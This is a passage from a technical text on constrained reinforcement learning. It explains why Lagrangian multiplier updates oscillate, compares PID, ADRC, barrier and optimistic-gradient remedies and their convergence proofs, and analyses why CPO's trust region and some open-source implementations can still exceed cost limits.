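The strongest guarantees for the basic primal-dual method concern the average over training, because the multiplier updates bound the average excess cost. Each update raises λ by at least η(J_C − d), so if λ starts at zero, the average excess over T updates is at most the final λ divided by ηT. If λ stays bounded, this average shrinks towards zero as T grows, even if the costs of individual policies swing widely.

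Ding and colleagues turned this kind of argument into precise bounds for natural policy gradients. They assume a finite problem, a separate parameter for every state-action pair, exact gradients, and rewards and costs between 0 and 1 per step. If some policy has a margin of ξ below the limit, then after T updates

- the average shortfall in reward is at most 7/((1 − γ)²√T);
- the average excess cost is at most (2/ξ + 4ξ)/((1 − γ)²√T).

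The bounds don't depend on the number of states or actions, but they are loose in practice. In the two-action example, with ξ = 0.3 and no discounting, they guarantee an average excess of at most 0.01 only after about 620,000 updates.

Over a full round of the cycle in the table, λ returns to its starting value, so the excesses and the slack cancel exactly. The average expected cost and the average reward are both 0.3, as under the best feasible policy. Lu and colleagues ran the same method that Ding and colleagues analysed, so the oscillation they observed is compatible with the theorem.

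An engineer can deploy the average only as a mixture policy, by storing every policy from training and drawing one at random for each episode. Lu and colleagues object that this takes a lot of memory and that any single policy may violate the limit badly. If the engineer instead draws one policy from the cycle and keeps it, there is a 41% chance that it exceeds the limit.

Averaging the parameters instead of the policies doesn't solve the problem, because the average of two safe parameter settings can exceed the cost limit, as in the earlier example with two successive choices. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that finding parameters that reproduce an average policy is itself difficult.

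They propose instead to train one policy that takes the multiplier λ as an extra input, and to keep raising and lowering λ with the measured shortfall during deployment. They prove that the long-run average meets the requirements with probability one, and that the reward falls short of the best possible by an amount proportional to the multiplier's step size. The proof assumes the Slater condition, bounded rewards and an optimal policy for each λ. In a test where the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions, respectively, all 100 runs met all four requirements.

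This would suit the warehouse robot whose owner pays for the total number of broken parts, but not a robot that can injure people, because the agent still alternates between periods above and below the limit.

### Slowing the multiplier down

Some convergence theorems do concern the policy itself, but they require λ to change much more slowly than θ. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, use this approach, known as two-time-scale convergence. Both step sizes shrink during training, and they have to satisfy three conditions:

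- the steps of each variable add up to infinity, so that it can travel any distance;
- the squares of the steps have a finite sum, so that random errors in the estimates eventually die out;
- the multiplier's step divided by the policy's step tends to zero.

Step sizes of 1/k^0.6 for the policy and 1/k for the multiplier, at update k, would qualify. In the long run, λ then changes so much more slowly than the policy that the policy in effect adapts fully to each value of λ before λ changes. Tessler and colleagues conclude that the policy and λ converge with probability one to a fixed point, which may be only a local optimum. To ensure that this point is feasible, they also assume that every local minimum of the expected cost is feasible, so a policy that keeps lowering its cost can't get stuck above the limit.

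The standard theory behind such results also requires the best policy to change continuously with λ. In the two-action example, the best policy jumps at λ = 1. If the policy adapts fully before each multiplier update and η = 0.1, λ rises from 0 to 1.05 in 15 updates and then stays within 0.07 of the correct value, 1, but the policy keeps switching between p = 1 and p = 0. A smaller η brings λ closer to 1 but doesn't make the policy steadier.

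Even where the theorem applies, it concerns the limit of infinitely many updates. In their 2023 paper on last-iterate convergence, Ding and colleagues object that convergence can be arbitrarily slow, that the policy can oscillate and overshoot during any finite training run, and that methods with two speeds are hard to tune. Step sizes that shrink during training can also lengthen the multiplier's delay. With a step size of 1/k at update k, λ would have reacted 350 times more slowly when the ant learned to run than at the first update.

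The final policies can still be close to the limit. Tessler and colleagues trained six simulated robots using PPO with an adjustable multiplier and a limit of 25% on average motor torque. Five of the robots ended between 24% and 26.7%, with three above the limit, and the sixth ended at 15.2%. Torque can vary smoothly, so these tasks may resemble the choice of speed more than the choice between two actions.

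## Can a better multiplier update stop the oscillation?

Changing how the algorithm sets the multiplier λ can stop most of the oscillation with almost no extra computation. The first overshoot is harder to remove. If the update learns the correct λ from accumulated excess cost, the policy has to exceed the limit while λ is being learned. An update that penalizes cost earlier can avoid this, but the policy's cost then tends to settle away from the limit.

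### The multiplier as a controller

Engineers who want to hold a quantity at a target, such as the temperature of an oven, often use a PID controller, which sets its output from three measures of the error. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, use one to set λ. Their error is the excess cost, e = J_C − d, and at each update

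λ = max(0, K_P·e + K_I·S + K_D·D).

- The proportional term uses e, the current excess.
- The integral term uses S, the running sum of e over all updates, with a floor at zero.
- The derivative term uses D, the recent rise in J_C, or zero if J_C has fallen.

K_P, K_I and K_D are constants called gains. Plain multiplier ascent adds ηe to λ at every update, so it is integral control alone, with K_I = η and the other two gains at zero. Integral controllers respond late. In the undamped cycle of the two-action example, λ peaks a quarter of a cycle after the cost does, when the cost has already fallen back to the limit. Stooke and colleagues found the same quarter-cycle lag when they trained a simulated four-legged robot.

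### What the proportional term adds

Take the two-action example again, with a policy step and an integral gain of 1. In continuous time, the updates are

dθ/dt = 1 − λ, with λ = K_P(p − 0.3) + S,

dS/dt = p − 0.3.

Without the proportional term, the quantity H from the previous section stayed constant, so the policy circled the solution forever. With the term added, and with S replacing λ in the formula for H, H changes at the rate −K_P(p − 0.3)². It falls whenever the cost differs from the limit, so the policy spirals in to the solution.

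Close to the solution, let x be the distance of θ from its best value. Then p − 0.3 is about 0.21x, and the two equations combine into

x″ + 0.21K_P·x′ + 0.21x = 0.

This describes a weight on a spring with friction proportional to K_P. With K_P = 1, each swing is about a quarter the size of the one before. Critical damping, the least friction that prevents any swinging, requires 0.21K_P = 2√0.21, or K_P ≈ 4.4. At that value, a run that starts at p = 0.3 with λ = 0 peaks at about p = 0.47 instead of 0.77 and returns to the limit without going below it.

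Stooke and colleagues derive the general version. Under plain multiplier ascent, damping comes only from the curvature of the reward and the cost, as in the choice-of-speed example. The proportional term adds damping along the direction in which the cost changes fastest, and it never removes any.

Even with the proportional and derivative terms, the policy still has to exceed the limit during training. Once it settles at the limit, both terms are zero, so the integral term has to supply the whole multiplier. S must therefore reach 1, so the excess cost over the run adds up to 1 (in general, to the correct multiplier divided by K_I). This is still a large improvement on the undamped cycle, which adds an excess of 2 in every round.

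A high proportional gain also passes errors in the measured cost on to λ. If the agent estimates p = 0.3 from ten episodes, the standard error is 0.145. Multiplied by 4.4, an error of that size moves λ by about 0.64 in a typical update, when the correct value of λ is 1. Stooke and colleagues therefore feed smoothed costs into the proportional and derivative terms.

The derivative term can raise λ while the policy is still feasible. In the two-action example, a derivative gain of 4.8 on its own halves the speed at which the expected cost approaches the limit, and λ is already 0.5 when the cost reaches the limit. The term depends on the cost's curvature as well as its slope, and Stooke and colleagues warn that it may cause instability.

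### PID control on simulated robots

Stooke and colleagues tested their controller on Safety Gym, using PPO and three robots: a point, a car and a four-legged robot with 12 joints. With plain multiplier ascent, the cost oscillated, or overshot and settled slowly, in most environments. In a task where the four-legged robot had to press buttons, a proportional gain of 1 damped the oscillations at all four cost limits they tried, from 50 to 200.

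They also tried a faster integral term alone. On another task with the same robot, raising K_I made the oscillations smaller and shorter until they disappeared, but the robot then earned less reward, probably because a high K_I made λ swing between very low and very high values, so the policy learned almost nothing about reward at many updates. Adding a proportional term kept λ fairly steady and the reward high over a wide range of K_I. In all four environments they studied in detail, it also reduced the cost regret, the total amount by which cost exceeded the limit during training, for every K_I below 0.1.

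The derivative term removed the visible overshoot in the button task. In two other tasks, Stooke and colleagues raised the cost limit partway through training, from 10 to 35 and from 50 to 100. The derivative term made the cost climb to the new limit more gradually, which would give a human supervisor more time to intervene.

The right gains depend on the units of reward, as does the right size for a fixed penalty. If all rewards are ten times larger, the gains must be too. To avoid this, the algorithm can rescale the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient. When Stooke and colleagues did this on the simplest task, learning looked nearly identical with the rewards divided by ten, unchanged or multiplied by ten.

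### A quadratic term in the objective

Friction can also come from the objective that the policy maximises. Dai, Ji and colleagues, in *Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, propose APPO, whose policy step maximises

J_R − (σ/2)·max(0, J_C − d + λ/σ)²,

where σ is a positive constant. The gradient of this objective puts a price of λ + σ(J_C − d) on cost, or zero if that is negative. The price is the same as under a proportional term with gain σ. APPO then sets λ to this price, measured at the new policy.

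The squared term also breaks the tie that makes a fixed penalty fail. At λ = 1 in the two-action example, only p = 0.3 maximises the APPO objective. If the policy adapts fully to each λ, it moves to p = 0.3 + (1 − λ)/σ. Starting from λ = 0 with σ = 4.4, p goes to 0.53, λ rises to 1, and the next policy is exactly at the limit. A larger σ makes this single violation smaller. APPO raises σ during training whenever the violation is larger than 1/σ, and Dai and colleagues prove that any σ above some finite threshold leaves the solution of each policy update unchanged.

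APPO's penalty starts before the policy reaches the limit, at an expected cost of d − λ/σ, which is earlier than a pure penalty on violations would start. But an ordinary Lagrangian with the same λ applies the full λ at every expected cost, so APPO's penalty is weaker below the limit. When λ = 0, APPO applies no penalty until the policy exceeds the limit.

In each of eight simulated tasks, APPO and PID control both finished with a mean cost within the limit. APPO earned more reward in seven tasks, from slightly more to almost four times as much in the task where a point robot presses buttons (8.6 against 2.3). The two earned the same in the eighth, a running humanoid. Dai and colleagues describe the three PID gains as hard to tune, so some of the difference may come from tuning. A mean within the limit is also weak evidence about single runs when the spread is wide. In one task with a limit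 of 25, APPO's mean cost was 23.9 with a 95% interval of ±52.3.

### A moving target for the cost

A controller can also aim for a target that moves gradually towards the limit. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, borrow a technique called active disturbance rejection control. It has two parts:

- A reference path starts at the current expected cost and its current rate of change, and bends smoothly towards d.
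- An observer, a small running calculation, estimates the combined effect of everything except λ on the cost, such as the policy's improving skill, and the controller adjusts λ to cancel it.

If the expected cost starts at 60 and stays there, with a limit of 25 and a path speed of 0.1, the target is about 51 after 10 time units, 39 after 20 and 26 after 50. So the method deliberately allows violations early in training to avoid the sharp corrections that set off oscillation.

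If the path is the constant d, the formula reduces to a PID rule, so the observer matters mainly because it determines the gains. Zhang and colleagues derive a lower bound on the observer's gain that guarantees stability in a simplified model and estimate that bound from the costs seen during training.

They report cutting the rate of violations by up to 74%, but the benefit varied a lot. The table gives the share of training in which the cost exceeded the limit, for two tasks and two underlying algorithms, PPO and TD3 (a method that reuses old data).

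| Task and algorithm | Plain ascent | PID | Disturbance rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarPush, PPO | 68% | 62% | 42% |
| CarPush, TD3 | 81% | 70% | 41% |
| RacecarGoal, PPO | 81% | 72% | 47% |
| RacecarGoal, TD3 | 75% | 73% | 71% |

Much of the gain came from the reference path. In a separate test on RacecarGoal with PPO, the full method violated the limit 33% of the time, compared with 65% without the path. The results also depend on tuning. Raising the path speed from 0.1 to 0.25 increased the violation rate from 33% to 63%, which was still below the 79% under PID control. In a swimming task, the method's fully trained policies still exceeded the limit 12% to 14% of the time, compared with 28% to 38% under PID control.

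### Charging for cost before the limit

All the updates so far that settle exactly at the limit rely on a sum of past excess cost. A method can do without that sum if the multiplier depends directly on how close the policy's expected cost is to the limit.

*Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that steepens as the policy nears the limit. When the policy's expected cost is m below the limit, the penalty's weight on cost is 1/(τm), where τ is a constant set by the designer. This weight would become infinite at the limit, so the method fixes it at τ once m falls below 1/τ².

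In the two-action example, the policy stops where the multiplier equals 1, which leaves a margin of 1/τ below the limit. With τ = 10, it settles at p = 0.2 and gives up 0.1 of reward, and with τ = 100 it settles at p = 0.29. This loss matches the bound that Yang and colleagues prove, which is 1/τ for a single limit (plus a term for an exploration bonus described below). If the steps are small and the agent knows its expected cost exactly, the policy approaches this point from below and never exceeds the limit.

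The barrier is less reliable when costs are estimated. At p = 0.2, the average cost over ten episodes is 0.3 or more about 32% of the time, and the multiplier then jumps from 1 to its maximum of 10. The maximum also has to be larger than the correct multiplier, or the policy can exceed the limit and stay above it.

The method encourages exploration near the cost limit by giving a bonus to actions with a large effect on cost. The bonus depends on the absolute size of the effect, so an action that raises the cost gets the same bonus as one that lowers it by the same amount.

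In four tasks where a robot had to run under a speed limit, the method's final mean cost was below the limit every time. A Lagrangian version of TRPO exceeded the limit in three and earned less reward in all four. The comparison doesn't include PID control.

Yang and colleagues also state that any Lagrangian method's total violation exceeds their method's by an amount that grows without bound. This can't be true of every problem. In the choice-of-speed example, plain multiplier ascent has a total violation of 1.4 however long it runs, so no method can improve on it by more than 1.4.

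### Solving for the multiplier at each update

*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) starts from the multiplier λ that minimizes the Lagrangian for the current policy. Even when the agent knows the expected cost exactly, this λ is zero if the policy is feasible and the largest allowed value if it is not. An entropy bonus doesn't change this, because the entropy of a fixed policy doesn't depend on λ.

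Their method replaces it with a gradual response. At each update, it picks the λ that solves

λ = β(J_C + M − d),

within a lower bound of zero and an upper bound. Here β is a constant and M is a weighted average of the episodes' costs, in which episodes with a high reward after the penalty count for more. If all episodes have the same cost, M equals J_C, so the penalty starts when the cost passes half the limit.

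The method has no memory, so nothing guarantees that its multiplier is correct at the limit. In the two-action example, the policy settles where λ = 1. M equals p there, so p = (0.3 + 1/β)/2. With β = 5 this is 0.25, and with β = 2 it is 0.4, which is over the limit. Only β = 1/0.3 gives exactly 0.3. Yu and colleagues prove more generally that the method finds the optimum if β equals the correct multiplier divided by the weighted cost at the optimum, but the designer knows neither number in advance. For other values of β, they bound both the violation and the lost reward. Raising β tightens the bound on the violation but loosens the bound on the lost reward.

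They also prove convergence for finite problems with an entropy bonus, provided that the policy and the multiplier don't react too strongly to each other. The product of the two sensitivities has to be below 1, and a small enough β ensures this.

In a task where a four-legged robot ran under a cost limit of 25, the share of updates above the limit fell from 38.7% with PPO-Lagrangian to 6.7%, and reward stayed almost the same. In a walking task, the share fell from 41.7% to 13.0%. The multiplier λ changed about ten times as much per update as under plain ascent, so large changes in λ are not harmful in themselves. A simpler variant that also started penalizing cost at half the limit, but didn't adapt to the current mean cost, exceeded the limit in 24.8% of updates on the four-legged robot.

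Yu and colleagues also compared methods on 18 versions of six game-like tasks in which the agent sees only camera images. Only their method kept its mean cost within the limit in all 18. Its cost was often far below the limit, as expected from a penalty that starts early. In the hardest version of one task, it had a cost of 2.85 against a limit of 50 and a reward of 2.87, while human players had a cost of 31.4 and a reward of 9.

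### Proving that the final policy converges

These experiments show less oscillation, but most of the controllers have no proof that a realistic algorithm's final policy is near the best feasible policy. A separate line of theoretical work proves this for simpler settings.

The regularised method in the 2023 paper by Ding and colleagues gives its entropy bonus and its quadratic term in λ the same weight, τ. In the two-action example, the updates become

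dθ/dt = 1 − λ − τθ,

dλ/dt = p − 0.3 − τλ.

The two new terms damp the oscillation. With τ = 0.08, each swing is about a third the size of the one before. But the terms also shift the point where the policy settles. The last term keeps pushing λ down, so the policy has to stay above the cost limit to keep λ up, and it settles at p = 0.38. A smaller τ moves this point closer to 0.3 but damps the oscillation less. Ding and colleagues balance these effects by shrinking τ and the step size together, and prove that the reward shortfall and the excess cost are both at most ε after a number of updates proportional to 1/ε⁶, ignoring logarithmic factors.

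Their alternative, the optimistic gradient method, keeps the same resting point. It uses the previous gradient to predict where the policy and the multiplier will go next, computes the gradient at that predicted point, and uses it to take a step from the original point. Because this gradient comes from slightly further along the cycle, it points slightly inwards. With steps of 0.1 in the two-action example, optimistic updates move about 13% closer to the solution in each round, whereas plain updates spiral outwards.

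Ding and colleagues prove that the optimistic method's error shrinks by at least a constant factor per update. The proof requires that all optimal policies visit any given state equally often and that episodes can start in any state. The factor depends on the problem and may be very close to 1.

They compared both methods with plain primal-dual updates and PID control on a small problem, using a step size of 0.1 throughout. The plain method oscillated and ended over the cost limit, while the regularised and optimistic methods ended within it and had high reward. PID control hardly oscillated, but its reward was far below the best, so a method can avoid oscillation without finding a good policy.

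### Faster rates and weaker assumptions

Lu and colleagues instead use dual descent, in which an inner loop finds the best policy for the current λ, with an entropy bonus, before λ moves. The bonus makes the best policy change smoothly with λ, so λ can move steadily to its resting value if its steps are small. λ doesn't oscillate because the policy never lags behind it.

The inner loop takes a lot of computation, so Lu and colleagues also analyse versions that take only one or a few policy steps per multiplier step. The table shows how fast the number of policy-gradient evaluations required in each proof grows as the error shrinks, ignoring logarithmic factors. The last column gives the extra work needed to halve the error.

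| Method | Evaluations grow as | Work to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues, regularised | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times |
| Müller and colleagues (2024) | 1/ε¹⁰ | 1,024 times |
| Lu and colleagues, full inner loop | 1/ε² | 4 times |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy step | 1/ε⁵ | 32 times |
| Lu and colleagues, one policy step after a well-trained start | 1/ε³·⁵ | 11 times |

In the last version, the algorithm starts by solving the first inner problem accurately. With K policy steps per multiplier step, the exponent is then 2 + 3/2^K, so three policy steps reduce it to about 2.4.

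Lu and colleagues also list the assumptions behind earlier proofs for finite problems. Most of these proofs require that episodes can start in every state, which for a robot would include states in which it has already fallen or hit something. The result of Müller and colleagues avoids this assumption but covers only episodes of a fixed length. Lu and colleagues say that the regularised method of Ding and colleagues needs this assumption, although Ding and colleagues write that their method does not. The new proofs do not need this assumption and allow several cost limits.

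The version by Lu and colleagues with one policy step brought both the lost reward and the violation to zero on the two-action problem where plain primal-dual updates kept oscillating. That problem has only one state, so it is a weak test of a method meant for robots. The theory also doesn't extend to neural networks. For large problems, it covers policies whose action scores are weighted sums of fixed features, and reaching an error of ε requires the error from using those features to be of order ε⁴ or smaller.

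Most of these proofs also assume that the algorithm knows its gradients exactly. Müller and colleagues removed this assumption for finite problems by having the agent explore an unknown environment and build a model of it. The number of episodes they needed grew as 1/ε¹⁴. In *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026) reduced this to 1/ε⁶ and extended the approach to some problems with very many states, without building a model.

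### Tightening the limit

A guarantee that the final excess is at most ε still allows a small violation. Training with a stricter limit, d − δ, can prevent this, because a final policy that exceeds the stricter limit by at most δ still satisfies the original limit d. Ding and colleagues prove that for a small enough ε, some δ eliminates the final violation while keeping the reward within ε of the best.

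In the two-action example with τ = 0.08, training with a limit of 0.215 makes the policy settle at exactly p = 0.3. An engineer usually can't calculate the right amount of tightening, δ, because it depends on unknown features of the problem. If δ is too small, the policy still violates the original limit. If it is too large, each unit of unnecessary tightening reduces reward by roughly the correct multiplier. The method also requires that some policy can meet the stricter limit, which is impossible if costs are never negative and d = 0.

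Even then, the guarantee covers only policies late in training. If the run with the stricter limit starts at p = 0.215 and λ = 0, the expected cost climbs to about 0.70, more than twice the real limit, before it settles at 0.3. Regularisation damps the later swings but hardly affects the first, because λ still has to climb from zero. With the original limit and a start at p = 0.3, the expected cost peaks at 0.76 with regularisation and 0.77 without it.

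## Why does a trust-region method such as CPO still break the limit?

The multiplier updates in the previous sections react to costs that the agent has already incurred. CPO, the trust-region method of Achiam and colleagues, instead predicts the expected cost of each candidate policy and moves only to one whose predicted cost is within the limit. The new policy can still break the limit because the prediction is imperfect, since CPO makes it from a finite batch of episodes that all come from the old policy.

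### Predicting the cost of an untried policy

CPO starts from an exact formula called the performance-difference identity. For an old policy π and a new policy π′,

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) = (average of A_C) / (1 − γ),

where A_C is the cost advantage under the old policy. The average runs over the states that the new policy visits and the actions it chooses there. Dividing by 1 − γ turns an average per step into a discounted total.

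The agent can't compute this formula before running the new policy, because the formula depends on which states that policy will visit. CPO therefore uses a surrogate, an estimate that replaces those states with the ones the old policy visited and so needs only the old data. The surrogate is accurate for tiny changes in policy, but its error grows roughly with the square of the change.

The surrogate is exact in the two-action example, which has only one state, but not in the first section's example of two successive choices, where the agent incurs a cost of 1 only if it takes the risky action both times. Suppose both probabilities rise from 0.5 to 0.55. The surrogate adds 0.05 × 0.5 for each choice and predicts an expected cost of 0.30, but the true value is 0.55², or 0.3025. The surrogate is 0.0025 too low because it calculates the effect of the second choice using the old probability of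 0.5 that the agent took the first risk.

This error can be much larger in long episodes. Suppose an agent walks along a path of 100 steps, turns back at each step with probability 0.01, and incurs a cost of 1 if it reaches the end. Without discounting, its expected cost is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 0.366. If a new policy halves the probability of turning back, the surrogate predicts a cost of 0.551, but the true cost is 0.606. With a limit of 0.56, CPO could accept this policy. The probability of turning back changes by only half a percentage point at each step, but the effect compounds over 100 steps.

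### One update, step by step

The surrogate is reliable only near the old policy, so CPO chooses the new policy from a trust region. This region contains every policy whose KL divergence from the old one, averaged over the states in the data, is at most δ. The KL divergence at a state is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over actions drawn from the new policy. Achiam and colleagues used δ = 0.01. In the two-action example at p = 0.25, this allows values of p from about 0.19 to 0.31.

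The update then picks the policy in the trust region with the highest surrogate reward among those whose surrogate cost is at most d. Solving this exactly would be too expensive for a neural network with thousands of parameters, so CPO simplifies it. Let Δ be the change in θ, g and b the gradients of reward and cost, F the Fisher information matrix, and c = J_C − d the current excess cost. The simplified problem is to

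- maximise g·Δ,
- subject to c + b·Δ ≤ 0,
- and ½Δ·FΔ ≤ δ.

The first two lines replace reward and cost with straight-line approximations, and the third replaces the KL divergence with a quadratic one. With a single cost limit, the solution has a formula:

Δ = F⁻¹(g − λb)/κ.

Here λ is the weight on cost and κ sets the step length. Both depend on q = g·F⁻¹g, r = g·F⁻¹b and s = b·F⁻¹b.

- If the best step for reward alone already satisfies the cost condition, then λ = 0 and κ = √(q/2δ). This is the step that TRPO, the reward-only method, would take.
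- If that step breaks the cost condition but other steps in the trust region satisfy it, then κ = √((q − r²/s)/(2δ − c²/s)) and λ = (r + κc)/s.
- If no step in the trust region satisfies the cost condition, CPO ignores reward and takes a recovery step that only lowers cost.

Finally, a line search checks the proposed step against the surrogate cost and the KL divergence, both computed without the simplifications. If the step fails, CPO shortens it, for example by a fifth, and checks again.

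In the two-action example at p = 0.2, the longest step in the trust region has a predicted cost of only 0.257, so λ = 0. At p = 0.25, the cost condition limits the step in θ to 0.05/0.1875 = 0.267 under the straight-line approximation, but this step would give p = 0.303. The line search rejects it, shortens it by a fifth and accepts p = 0.292. The next update gives p = 0.298, and later ones approach 0.3 from below. With exact costs and a single state, CPO therefore converges to the best feasible policy without breaking the limit.

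### A multiplier without memory

CPO calculates λ from scratch at each update instead of adjusting the previous value, so in this run λ jumps from 0 to its correct value of 1 in one update, before any violation.

Because CPO has no memory of past violations, it doesn't correct a persistent prediction error. Suppose the true cost of each new policy is 0.01 higher than predicted. Every CPO update then targets a cost of 0.30 and produces 0.31. A multiplier that accumulates excess cost would keep rising until the violation disappeared.

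Such errors may persist because CPO's steps don't become shorter near the best policy. Unless the reward and cost gradients are exactly parallel, moving the policy along the limit can increase the predicted reward, and CPO computes the largest such step the trust region allows. Close to the best feasible policy, the predicted gain may be mostly noise, but the proposed step still has the full length, and only the line search can shorten it.

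### What the guarantee allows

Achiam and colleagues prove a worst-case bound for the update before the straight-line simplification. If the surrogates are free of sampling error, the new policy's expected cost is at most

d + √(2δ)·γ·ε_C/(1 − γ)².

ε_C is the largest absolute value, across all states, of the average cost advantage of the new policy's actions. If ε_C = 1, then in the most affected state, following the new policy for one step and the old one afterwards changes the expected cost by 1.

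With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 1, the bound allows the policy to exceed the limit by about 1,400. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can't be more than 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the bound doesn't rule out any policy. With γ = 0.995, as in the 2017 experiments, the bound allows an excess of about 5,600, while the total discounted cost can't be more than 200.

The bound is so loose because its proof multiplies three worst cases:

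- The surrogate's error is at most ε_C/(1 − γ) times the total change in the states' shares of time.
- That total change is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average change in action probabilities, because a different action can alter every later state.
- The average change in action probabilities is at most √(δ/2) when the average KL divergence is at most δ.

A smaller trust region tightens the bound only slowly. With ε_C fixed at 1, δ would have to be about two million times smaller to reduce the allowed excess to 1. In practice, ε_C also tends to fall when the policy changes less, but the trust region doesn't guarantee this. It limits the average change over states, while ε_C depends on the worst state, which the agent may rarely visit.

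### The safe update that barely moves

The same theory provides an update that does keep every policy feasible, if the first policy is feasible and the estimates are exact. Instead of a trust region, it adds a penalty for moving away from the old policy to the predicted cost:

J_C + surrogate change in cost + β√KL ≤ d.

For the guarantee to hold, β must be at least √2·γ·ε_C/(1 − γ)², which is about 14,000 when γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 1. Suppose the current policy's expected cost is 10 below the limit, and a candidate policy has the same predicted cost. The candidate meets the condition only if √KL is at most 10/14,000, which means a KL divergence of at most 5 × 10⁻⁷. CPO's trust region allows a KL divergence of 0.01, so its steps can be about 140 times as long.

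At the limit, the margin is zero, so the policy can move only if its predicted cost falls by more than the penalty. The safe update also subtracts a similar penalty from the reward. For small steps, the predicted gain and √KL both grow in proportion to step length, so if the penalty coefficient is fixed and large, the best choice may be not to move. Achiam and colleagues judged the steps too small for practical use and replaced the penalties with the trust region. This change lets CPO learn at a useful speed but removes the guarantee of feasibility.

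### Noise at the boundary

*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, a documentation page for the open-source safe reinforcement learning library OmniSafe, lists sampling error among CPO's problems. Suppose an agent in the two-action example has reached p = 0.3 and runs 100 episodes to measure its cost. The standard error of the measured cost is √(0.21/100), or about 0.046, so the policy looks feasible about half the time.

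If the measured cost is 0.254, it is 0.046 below the limit, so CPO moves to about p = 0.35. If the measured cost is 0.346, CPO moves down to about 0.25. Each update changes the expected cost by about the measured gap, so the next policy's expected cost is roughly the limit minus the latest measurement error. About half of all policies then exceed the limit, by 0.037 on average. With 10,000 episodes per update, the average violation shrinks to about 0.004, but half of the policies still exceed the limit.

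The line search doesn't catch these violations because it uses the same batch of episodes. The designer could instead aim for a lower cost. To keep about 95% of the policies feasible with 100 episodes per update, the target would have to be about 0.07 below the limit, which also reduces the reward by 0.07.

Noise also affects the cost gradient, which determines how far the policy can move. *Constrained Proximal Policy Optimization* (Xuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that inaccurate cost estimates distort the set of policies in the trust region that CPO treats as feasible.

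Calculating the step adds numerical errors. Inverting F takes too much computation for a large network, so CPO approximates F⁻¹g and F⁻¹b with the conjugate gradient method, an iterative routine. *SB-TRPO* calls the exact formula for the step numerically fragile when F is large or ill-conditioned, meaning that small errors in F can cause large errors in the result. The line search may reject a bad step, but it can't correct it.

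### A cost critic that is too optimistic

CPO estimates cost advantages using a critic, a second neural network that predicts the future cost from each state. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared such predictions with the true costs, measured by averaging 1,000 episodes under the current policy. In several environments, the critics consistently underestimated the cost during training, both with CPO and with PID control of the multiplier.

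Gao and colleagues attribute this to choosing the action with the lowest estimated cost. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 1, and each estimate is independently and equally likely to be 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low. The lower estimate is 0.8 three times out of four and 1.2 otherwise, which averages 0.9. An algorithm that learns from the lower estimate will therefore underestimate the cost, even though each estimate is right on average.

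This explanation fits CPO less well than it fits algorithms such as Q-learning, which take a minimum over actions. CPO's critic learns from the costs of the current policy's own actions. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, describe underestimated cost as a particular problem for methods that reuse data from older policies. Methods such as CPO collect fresh data from the current policy, so they can enforce the limit more directly.

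CPO can also tolerate some kinds of bias. If the critic underestimates every state's future cost by the same amount, the error largely cancels when CPO compares actions. The bias matters when it is larger in dangerous states, because CPO then underestimates the extra cost of actions that lead to them.

Gao and colleagues reduced violations by adding an extra cost in states that resemble unsafe states from the previous batch. Their result doesn't show that the critic's bias caused the violations, since an extra cost would make the agent more careful even if the critic were accurate.

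Relying less on the critic can also lead to unsafe steps. Achiam and colleagues used an estimator with a setting between 0 and 1. At higher values, it uses observed costs further ahead before relying on the critic. In the tasks with more complex robots, a setting of 1 led to large overestimates of the cost gradient's size, and CPO took unsafe steps. They chose 0.5, although 0.92 worked nearly as well.

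### A limit that acts late

Until the limit comes within reach of the trust region, CPO takes the same steps as an algorithm that ignores cost. Milosevic and colleagues argue that this, together with noisy estimates of the cost advantage, explains why CPO tends to oscillate around the limit with large overshoots. (Their own method, C-TRPO, instead changes the shape of the trust region as the policy nears the limit.)

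In the two-action example, a full step near p = 0.3 changes the expected cost by about 0.065, more than a fifth of the limit. CPO can take steps of this size as it approaches the limit, relying on a single prediction of the cost to avoid crossing it. This works when the prediction is exact, but if the predicted cost is too low, one update can take the policy from clearly feasible to clearly infeasible. A smaller δ would reduce the overshoot but would also slow learning when the policy is far from the limit.

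### Mismatched units in published code

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CPO as more complex to implement than PPO-Lagrangian. One difficulty is that the algorithm has to combine the current gap between cost and limit with the predicted change in cost, and both must be in the same units. In at least two open-source libraries, the units don't match.

OmniSafe's CPO code computes the gap as the mean cost of a whole episode minus the limit. But it computes the predicted change by averaging the cost advantages over individual time steps, without multiplying by the episode length, or by 1/(1 − γ) as the 2017 formula requires. For a 1,000-step episode, the predicted change is therefore too small by a factor of roughly 1,000.

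OmniSafe also has a mismatch in discounting. Its episode cost is a plain sum, so a collision counts equally whenever it happens, but its cost advantages discount later costs. With γ = 0.99, a collision 100 steps after an action counts for at most 37% of its full cost in that action's advantage, and one 500 steps later counts for less than 1%. OmniSafe can subtract the mean from the cost advantages before the update, but this doesn't correct either mismatch.

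Suppose a full trust-region step could change the cost of an episode by 30. Because of the missing factor, the code would calculate a change of only 0.03. If the measured cost were 20 and the limit 25, it would treat every policy in the trust region as feasible and take a step for reward alone. If the measured cost were 30, it would treat every policy in the trust region as infeasible and take a step that only lowered cost. It would balance reward against cost only when the measured cost was within 0.03 of the limit.

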